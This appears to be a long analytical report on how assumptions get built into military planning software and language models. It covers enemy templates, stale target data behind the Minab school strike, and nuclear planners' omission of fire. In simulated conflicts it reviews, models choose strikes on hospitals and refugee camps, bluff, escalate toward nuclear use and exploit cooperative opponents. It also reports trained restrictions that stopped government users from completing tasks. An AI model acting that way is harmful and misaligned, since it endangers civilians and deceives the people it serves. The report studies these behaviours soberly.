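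According to Park and colleagues, the simulations that armies now use to judge plans follow fixed rules and handle the many variables in modern war poorly. The researchers want to replace these simulations with models trained on doctrine, historical combat data and the plans that officers judged best in tactical discussions. Such a system would judge everyone else's plans partly by one group of officers' idea of a good plan.

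### When the template is wrong

An invented continuation of the Hill 500 example shows how an error in the template can change the recommended plan. Suppose the battalion can attack along Route 1 or through a valley to the west, and nobody has found the enemy's artillery battery. The template puts the battery on a reverse slope from which it can hit Route 1 but not the valley, and the program places it there in nine out of ten simulated fights. In the tenth, the battery is in a wood from which it can hit only the valley. An attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time under artillery fire and 80 per cent of the time without it.

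The valley then has a success rate of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 per cent, and Route 1 has 44 per cent, so the program recommends the valley. But suppose the enemy has learned that drones find guns on reverse slopes within minutes, and it now hides them in woods seven times out of ten. The true figures are then 52 per cent for the valley and 68 per cent for Route 1, so the battalion should take Route 1.

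Simulating the fight ten thousand times makes the 76 per cent estimate more precise, but it doesn't test the assumption about the battery's position, because every run draws that position from the same template. If the software judges a plan's reliability by how much its results vary between runs, the valley could look very reliable. The dashed line around the battery marks its position as a guess, but an officer who sees only the final ranking will miss this warning.

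An enemy can also exploit the template. It can assume that its opponents have read its doctrine, so it may put dummy guns on a reverse slope, where the template predicts them, to draw shells while the real guns fire from somewhere else.

Leaving out the template would often be worse, though, because planning from a map without estimated units means assuming that every unseen battery does not exist. Most armies also train their officers to follow doctrine. The template is best used as a starting guess that new evidence can overturn. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, imagines software that flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable nearby, and look for further signs of each. Using software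 this way requires time to investigate and a good definition of a normal formation.

### Bias from data and categories

A program that learns from examples can acquire an assumption that nobody wrote down as a rule. On the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bode and Bhila trace bias in such programs through data collection, system design, use and later reviews. People decide at the start which records to collect, which to throw away as unimportant and how to label each one.

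Class imbalance is a related problem, in which the program recognises rare things less well than common ones. Suppose a developer trains a program on 950 pictures of army trucks and 50 of ambulances. A program that labels every picture "army truck" is right 95 per cent of the time and misses every ambulance. The developer can reduce this bias by adding ambulance pictures or by making missed ambulances count for more during training, but someone first has to notice the problem, which the high overall accuracy hides.

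Categories can cause problems even when every label is accurate. If a system has only the categories "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", a farm truck that carried ammunition on Monday and vegetables on Tuesday has to go into one of them. Bode and Bhila warn that rough categories can prevent a system from recognising what matters in a situation, especially in war, where good training data are scarce. They also imagine a system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist, which would consistently misjudge a very large number of people.

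Their example from a real programme is Maven, which was originally meant to help label data for the American campaign against the Islamic State group. They argue that its developers therefore had certain groups of people in mind. This is a reason to check how the system performs against other opponents and among other populations. Palantir and others have since expanded Maven greatly, and the argument does not show that today's system still depends on those early labels.

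Performance can fall sharply when conditions change. Military Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the gap between the Air Force program's confidence and its accuracy is a reason not to accept a system's own confidence estimates.

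### Why old assumptions stay in use

Databases take years to fill, so armed forces keep using them, and an entry can become false without anyone changing it. This appears to have happened before the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Ali and Stewart (2026) reported the problem within two weeks in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

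The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times, describes how the entry stayed in the target database. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The imagery they used was seven years old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

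Reports disagree about how far AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and says the site was probably on a target list the US military had compiled over decades. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a later Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review lists overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts among the causes. Erfan puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Both accounts are compatible with the stale database entry, which would have misled any planning tool that used it.

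Reviews after a failure are supposed to correct such entries. In March, Orenstein argued that the law of armed conflict requires learning from the strike and preventing the next failure (*When Intelligence Fails*, 2026). In July, CNN reported that leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

Assumptions also last because developers reuse old code. A developer who needs to calculate losses will often reuse a module that already works. That module may have been written for a simulation of tank battles on open plains, with a default loss rate that made sense there. If a later program uses it for fighting in a city, the default stays in place unless someone checks and changes it. The original programmer may have explained the number in a report that the new team doesn't have.

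Official approval can also keep an old number in use. An armed force may accredit a combat model before relying on it, which means certifying the model as acceptable for a particular purpose. This is a sensible safeguard against untested software, but changing a rating or an equation can mean repeating the tests and paperwork, so a manager with a deadline has a reason to keep the accredited version. Accreditation may also make the model seem credible for purposes its examiners never considered.

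Armies have little evidence about combat other than past wars. A system trained on historical battles may learn how armies fought before cheap drones became common. The most recent war is not always a better guide, because the next opponent may have different weapons and fight on different terrain.

Software can also produce data that seem to confirm its own assumptions. Suppose two valleys hide ten rocket launchers each. The software's enemy template rates launchers as more likely to be in the northern valley, so the headquarters sends 80 of its 100 drone flights there and 20 to the southern one. If every ten flights find one launcher, the crews find eight in the north and two in the south. A new version of the software trained on these finds will put 80 per cent of launchers in the north. Analysts can easily correct the bias by comparing finds per flight, which are equal in the two valleys,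 but only if someone recorded where the drones flew.

Bode and Bhila describe the same loop with people instead of launchers. If a system keeps marking people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood as suspects, those markings can become evidence that others like them are threats. They also cite research suggesting that people may adopt a system's bias and repeat it after they stop using the system. Replacing the software may therefore not remove the assumption.

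Results in the field are a limited check on plans. Pfaff points out that a person can check whether a program has correctly identified a tank, but cannot know beforehand whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. Pfaff adds that when people cannot check a program's output against reality, they tend to trust it if it matches their experience. Officers can therefore find an outdated assumption convincing because they learned the same thing at staff college.

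Secrecy reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knows how a template works can deceive it. Software suppliers can also limit scrutiny, and Park and colleagues list companies' proprietary restrictions as one reason public evaluations are scarce. If only the company can inspect or change a rating, the army must suspect that the rating is wrong and then persuade or pay the company to fix it.

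### Blast without fire in nuclear planning

In the best-documented case of such persistence, American nuclear war planners for decades calculated blast damage but left out fire damage. Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford University, told the story in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). Declassified documents collected in Burr's *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004) support much of her account.

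A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air that crushes buildings. It also gives off enough heat to ignite paper, wood and furniture over a wide area, and the separate fires can join into a mass fire. The most intense mass fires, called firestorms, draw in violent winds and reach extreme temperatures. Eden considers a 300-kiloton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. She calculates that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would destroy.

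Eden traces the habit of counting only blast to the Second World War. The US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led it to study how explosions damage particular structures, and it became very good at predicting that damage. After the war, American survey teams went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to measure blast damage. According to the physicist Harold Brode, the teams complained in some of their reports that fire damage made the measurements harder.

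By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had developed a system of vulnerability numbers to predict how well different targets would withstand blast. Nuclear tests refined the system. For a test called Annie in March 1953, the testers made a house in the Nevada desert highly fire-resistant to measure the effect of blast on it. This was good practice for studying blast, but planners learned nothing about fire from it.

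Others in government did expect fires. In a 1952 study, Project RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, predicted that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm up to four miles from the explosion. In 1957, Captain John Morse of the Atomic Energy Commission reported that the Pentagon had suppressed and destroyed all copies of a study that questioned planners' neglect of "bonus" effects, meaning damage beyond what they had counted on. According to the study, smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects. Morse mentioned radioactive fallout, not fire.

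In 1960, the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff prepared the first unified American plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, objected that the plan counted only blast damage. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that this made the plan require too many weapons. In a June 1961 study, the planning staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur" and continued to count only blast.

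Leaving fire out of the damage calculation could lead planners to assign more weapons than they need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan requires a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, and the blast calculation gives a single weapon a 70 per cent chance. The plan then needs two weapons, which together give 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If counting fire raised the single weapon's chance to 92 per cent, one would be enough. The second weapon would add little to the chance of destroying the target but may kill many more people in the surrounding city.

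Because the planning staff could not predict fire damage exactly, it counted that damage as zero. Suppose a firestorm has an even chance of doubling the damage. The average damage is then 1.5 times the blast damage, but a calculation that leaves out fire uses a multiplier of 1.0. Any multiplier between 1 and 2 would have been a rough estimate, but only using 1.0 meant assuming that no firestorm would ever happen.

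Brode began to change this in the late 1970s. In 1983, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. With funding from the Defense Nuclear Agency, Brode and his colleagues developed a method that would have let planners use one set of vulnerability numbers for both. In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. "Fire is gravy," he said, meaning that any fire damage came on top of an attack that was already devastating.

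Colley's reasoning makes sense if the only question is whether a target will be destroyed, because extra damage can't make the attack fail. But it is a poor reason for leaving fire out of an estimate of civilian deaths or of how many weapons to build. The vulnerability numbers served several purposes, so an assumption that was cautious for one could be risky for another.

### The dispute over Eden's account

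The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked the book in a Physics Today review, *Whole World on Fire* (2005), accusing Eden of seeing a government conspiracy where there was only ordinary inertia. The magazine printed several replies under the title *Book Review on Fire* (2005). Eden answered that she had argued against a conspiracy and had blamed entrenched ways of working. Brode defended her research and also doubted that there had been a conspiracy. Lewis thought Zimmerman had dismissed the book's real message about organisational dysfunction. In his own reply, Zimmerman accepted that perhaps he should not have called the book a diatribe.

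Zimmerman's technical objection is that Eden's example sets the explosion over the Pentagon too low, at 1,500 feet. For blast effects to be comparable, the height must grow with the cube root of the weapon's power. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. Eden's weapon is about 20 times as powerful, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so a comparable height is roughly 5,000 feet. A burst at that height would knock down buildings over a wider area than one at 1,500 feet, so Eden's example may exaggerate how much farther fire damage extends than blast damage in a typical attack on a city. Brode replied that 1,500 feet was reasonable for destroying the Pentagon itself, which has vital offices several floors underground.

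The size of the error is also uncertain. Eden estimates that counting fire would double the damage from modern weapons, and calls that estimate very conservative. Burr cites a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency that put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, or 4 to 25 times the area. Zimmerman says that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire at Hiroshima, though he agrees that very large weapons cause damage mainly by starting fires.

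Zimmerman is more persuasive about the early planners. He notes that reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not exist until the 1980s. A planner who left fire out in 1955 therefore had no reliable method to use. In a study reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, civilian experts at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that researchers had studied mass fires intensively but had no basis for estimating their probability.

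But nobody had a formula partly because the government concentrated on blast. Brode, who worked on blast for the first decades of his career, thinks the same effort on fire might have changed the earliest plans. He adds that specialists in structures helped create the targeting method, while no comparable fire experts took part. Planners then had good data on blast and poor data on fire, so continuing with blast seemed prudent. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary from Eden's research centre at Stanford, says that organisations that focus on what they do well may form a poor representation of the world.

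Zimmerman and Eden disagree less about persistence than the tone of his review suggests. He concedes that the targeting agencies did not change for five decades, even after receiving good new information. He contrasts this with how quickly engineers changed their methods after failures such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge. The collapse exposed a flaw in the engineers' methods, but nobody has fought a nuclear war that could test the vulnerability numbers.

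CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* gives Eden's view that physicists' knowledge cannot correct such an omission in a plan until someone puts it into the procedures and algorithms that planners use. Burr wrote in 2004 that the Pentagon had apparently taken more interest in mass fires in the late 1990s, but that the documents remained classified.

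### Evidence from current systems

The Minab case is the strongest public evidence that an old assumption can survive in the data behind current operations. But it concerns a target database and does not show which combat model or enemy template any planning program uses. Park and colleagues' proposal shows that engineers still favour combat-power indices and doctrinal templates in 2026, but not that any army's software uses them. COA-GPT's mostly stationary enemy is an assumption in a laboratory experiment, so it does not show what armies use either.

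Much less information is public about tools in daily use. Public sources do not show whether Maven uses Lanchester's equations in any form, how it fills in unseen enemy units or how old its ratings are. There are good reasons to expect reused code, accreditation and dependence on suppliers to preserve old numbers, but no case involving a planning tool is documented in nearly as much detail as the nuclear one.

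The nuclear case is also extreme, because the planners' predictions were never tested in war. A logistics officer who uses the wrong truck speed finds out when the convoy arrives late, and can correct the figure before the next convoy leaves. An estimate of how a foreign army corps will defend a river may go untested for thirty years, and its first test may be the battle the plan was written for.

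## What do language models add that nobody wrote down?

A person could at least find and correct the outdated entry for the school in Minab. A language model has no entry for the speed of a truck or the worth of a village. It writes a plan one fragment of text at a time, using billions of numbers adjusted in training to estimate which fragment should come next. If its plans tend to favour the shorter road, that tendency is spread across those numbers, and perhaps nobody decided on it.

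### Where choices enter a language model

The first source of these unwritten assumptions is the training text, whose parts about war probably include field manuals, campaign histories, news reports and a lot of fiction. Armies that publish their doctrine in English are likely to be better represented than armies that keep theirs secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude, treats it as undisputed that such models can reproduce mistaken judgements from their training data.

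The developer then trains the model further on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second program learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Suppose raters compare fast convoy plans with cautious ones, and 60 per cent of them prefer the fast plan. The difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A common version of this training has a setting, β, that controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. If the model used to write both kinds of plan equally often, successful training makes it write fast and cautious plans in a ratio of e^(0.41/β) to 1. With β at 1, 60 per cent of its plans are fast, which matches the raters' preference, but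 with β at 0.1 about 98 per cent are. A low β can therefore turn a mild preference among raters, who may never have seen a convoy, into something close to a rule, even though an engineer probably chose the value for other reasons.

Some developers also write down the principles they train towards. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling in the same dispute, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, on its principles, "like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". That phrase doesn't specify how much weight to give each in an artillery plan.

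Developers and integrators can also put standing instructions in front of every request, and users often don't see them. Even an instruction to keep answers short could make the model leave out the paragraph about what would make a plan fail. Integrators may also add an army's doctrine, as COA-GPT's developers did, or they can retrain the model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's model that the American company Scale AI retrained for work including drafting courses of action.

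The last source of unwritten assumptions is the user's wording. An officer who asks for "the fastest way to resupply the battalion" tells the model, perhaps without meaning to, that speed matters most.

| Layer | Who sets it | Can a military customer see it? | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developer | Rarely | Only by choosing another model |
| Later training | Developer, sometimes integrator | Mostly through the model's answers | By requesting a new version, or retraining a model whose files it holds |
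| Standing instructions | Developer and integrator | If the contract gives access | Its own, and the supplier's by agreement |
| Supplied doctrine | Integrator | Yes | Yes |
| Request | User | Yes | Yes, every time |

The litigation over Claude shows this division in unusual detail. The American military uses a special version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud companies test each new model on requests that resemble real work before approving it. After installation, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores the risk of each request, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The department knows how staffs use the model but, unlike Anthropic, can study its training mainly through its answers.

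An installed model does not change by itself, but its replacement may behave differently. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, ordered its AI office to get new commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. Staff who have learned over several months that one model underestimates fuel would have to find out whether its successor does the same.

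### Do the tools favour an American way of planning?

Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), two Norwegian officers who teach at their country's staff college, think AI can favour one national school of military thought over others. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three main traditions. Planners in the Anglo-American tradition look for the enemy's centre of gravity, the source of strength on which everything else depends. They break it down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities, then aim at the weak points. In the German tradition, a commander judges a changing situation to find the decisive place for the main effort, the *Schwerpunkt*, and tells subordinates what to achieve but not how. Soviet planners treated war as a system and timed attacks by successive waves of forces across great depth, so that the enemy never had time to recover.

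The three approaches could produce different plans for the same river crossing. An American-style staff might discover that the defence depends on a single fuel depot and plan to destroy it. A German-style commander might probe three crossings and send the reserve through whichever gives way. A Soviet-style staff might attack the front line, the reserves and the supply roads at the same time, with a second wave due the next morning.

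Sookermany and Slensvik argue that current AI fits the first approach best, because that approach already involves finding patterns and mapping networks. Officers may gradually adjust their thinking to what the software represents well and get less practice at improvising. Keeping a human in the loop would not prevent this, since the human's idea of a good plan would be changing too.

Their evidence comes from teaching, where student teams that followed the standard procedure often settled quickly on similar analyses and plans. Teams that spent longer asking what kept the enemy fighting came to markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. This is good evidence that a template can narrow people's thinking. But the article doesn't report the number of teams or any measure of whether the different conclusions were better, and it doesn't compare planning with and without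 an AI tool.

The published prototypes offer some support. COA-GPT's instructions contained American-style forms of manoeuvre, and even the South Korean design by Park and colleagues follows US Army doctrine for preparing intelligence. But researchers supplied the doctrine in both cases, and a German or Norwegian integrator could supply other manuals. Neither case shows what a language model does when nobody supplies any doctrine.

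The Soviet tradition is also a poor example of something that computers handle badly. Sookermany and Slensvik themselves list force ratios, logistics and tempo among its central concerns, and these are easy to quantify. Lanchester's equations and combat-power indices would suit a Soviet-style staff well. The argument better supports the claim that there is a bias towards things that can be calculated, which could favour Soviet methods as much as American ones.

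Their case is strongest for the German tradition, because a complete plan written in advance leaves less for subordinates to decide. COA-GPT, which gave each unit one order for the whole battle, is an extreme example. Even here the effect could be the opposite, because a commander who can get a new draft in seconds may find it easier to move the main effort when an opportunity appears.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking several models to plan the same river crossing, first with no doctrine and then with American, German and Russian manuals. Officers trained in each tradition would then sort the plans without knowing which manual, if any, the model had been given. If the plans written without doctrine mostly looked American, and the manuals made little difference, Sookermany and Slensvik would have a strong case.

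### Which targets did models choose?

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether models would choose unlawful or very harmful strikes in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one language model played all six invented nations. Each nation could choose three actions from a list of 30 in each of 14 turns. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as power stations and railway stations, serve both soldiers and civilians.

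Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with only the named region changed.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
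| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. Deliberately attacking them breaks the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful, depending on the expected harm and military advantage.

Each simulation has 252 choices, because six nations make three choices in each of 14 turns. Picking at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes, or one in every six choices. LLaMA-3.1 chose one about once in 73 choices and Gemini-2.5 once in 280, so the models mostly avoided these targets. This is still a poor record for a planning tool, because a staff that asks for hundreds of options would eventually get one that involves bombing a hospital.

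Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge on a supply route, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital. Each number is the average death toll of three real attacks from the past ten years, so one unusually deadly attack can distort it. Across the targets the models chose, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one question per model would have missed this increase.

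Differences between the models were clearer than differences between regions. LLaMA-3.1 chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, while GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes but some effect on dual-use strikes, which Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. It also does not show whether a model would treat Iranian and Polish towns differently, because the nations had no real names.

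Drinkall contrasts this method with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. Refusal is useful to measure, but a staff officer will seldom ask for a war crime. The officer is more likely to ask for ways to stop enemy reinforcements and receive a list with the railway station as the third item.

### Simulated nuclear crises

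In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied escalation, the step-by-step increase in the violence of a conflict. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack and were described in words, without numbers for their severity. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and told only the player whose action had changed.

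The models often bluffed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons restrained the models, though all-out strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

The models' results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to escalate. The totals imply that GPT-5.2 played four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. The deadlines were also part of particular crisis stories, so the stories may explain some of the difference. Twelve games are too few to conclude that one company's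 model is patient and another's is not, but the result is a good reason to test planning software both with and without time pressure.

Earlier studies had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where players could cooperate or betray each other. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this put it at a disadvantage. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to the spread of nuclear weapons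 and to arms control.

### What simulated choices can show about real plans

None of these simulations closely resembles the work of a planning staff. The models played heads of state, while a headquarters would ask them to compare routes or draft an order. A model that writes belligerent moves as a president may still write a sober supply plan, because the belligerence may come from the role it was given.

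The designs may also have encouraged violence. Half the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, and he acknowledges that this could have made the models more aggressive. The same model also controlled all six nations in his simulations, so an aggressive tendency could reinforce itself from turn to turn. Payne's instructions described one of the two powers as having a risk-tolerant leadership, and every contest produced a winner. A model that treated the exercise as a game to be won was arguably following its instructions.

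The rates are also hard to judge without a human comparison. Drinkall did not have officers choose from the same list, so nobody knows how their choices would compare with 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation. The study by Lamparth and colleagues did include people, but it covered only one crisis and used models that are now more than two years old. Newer models have also replaced those in Drinkall's and Payne's studies.

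The comparisons between models are more useful than the rates. Drinkall's models faced the same instructions, the same list and the same crises, so those features alone cannot explain why LLaMA-3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5. He concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Applying this to staff planning is an inference, since nobody in the study drafted a real order, but models that differ this much in their choice of targets would probably disagree about convoys at least sometimes. A department that replaces its models within 30 days of each release could therefore change that level of risk several times a year without anyone deciding to.

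### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

Suppliers can also state their values openly in contract terms. Anthropic's terms for the US military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They never prohibited planning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed operational planning among the ways the military was already using Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

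The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department of War asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, and the department ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

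Amodei defended the two limits differently. His objection to weapons that select and attack targets without people rests mainly on a design assumption, that today's models are not reliable enough. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. His case against mass surveillance is a value choice, so improving the model would not answer it. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where the law permits it, and gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

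At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that Anthropic objected only to two broad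 areas of use.

The department also made a practical argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said the company wanted to approve decisions in the chain. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the department took action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

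Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision a disgrace. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. She noted that the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models, and that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

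On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department on a separate exclusion, made under a 2018 law on government purchasing. That law covers manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company than the law in Lin's case, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It gave weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin's ruling describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

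Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling for the department. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. The ruling stands in the meantime.

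### Should a company set limits for an elected government?

Hegseth's main objection was that the president and the American people should decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The values of Amodei's company could change with its owners. If a few companies make the best models and all adopt the same restriction, they could prevent something Congress has deliberately allowed.

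Amodei replies that declining to sell a product for a particular use is different from commanding an army. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. Lin agreed that the department was free to switch. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's refusal left the government without a choice.

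This reply works best for a limit that both sides know before they sign. It works less well if a commander has to call a company during a battle, as Michael says Anthropic proposed. A contractual limit can also be hard to apply to planning software. The prohibition takes effect once a headquarters stops reviewing its list of artillery targets, but Anthropic would not know this had happened because it cannot see the requests.

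The objection applies more strongly to preferences that come from training. The Department of War could read Anthropic's two restrictions, argue about them and walk away, but it can't do that with whatever leads a model to suggest the railway station instead of the bridge. The department recognises part of this problem. Its January strategy rejects models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and orders tests of objectivity. Such a test can check whether a model gives the correct range of a howitzer, but it can't determine how many hours of delay a commander should accept to spare a village, because that is a value choice. Even a model from a supplier with no restrictions will lean towards some number of hours, which the contract won't state.

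## Can tests and reviews expose built-in choices?

A military customer can look for built-in choices by running the software on practice problems before anyone relies on it. The US Air Force has tested planning tools this way, somewhat openly, in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

### The DASH experiments of 2025

Each of the three experiments in 2025 covered one step of planning. Software teams wrote small programs for that step and tested them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other weapons from screens during a fight. DASH 1, in April, covered deciding which actions against something on the map are possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that four companies, an Air Force team,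 and American and Canadian battle managers took part. The crews first fought a simulated battle with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new programs. With the programs, their average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, at about the same error rate as people.

The order of the runs favoured the software because the crews had practised before they received it. Letting half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

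During DASH 2 in July, six companies and an Air Force team built programs that rank the available weapons for destroying an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the programs answered in under ten seconds, gave 30 times as many options as teams without them, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to read the solutions to one problem.

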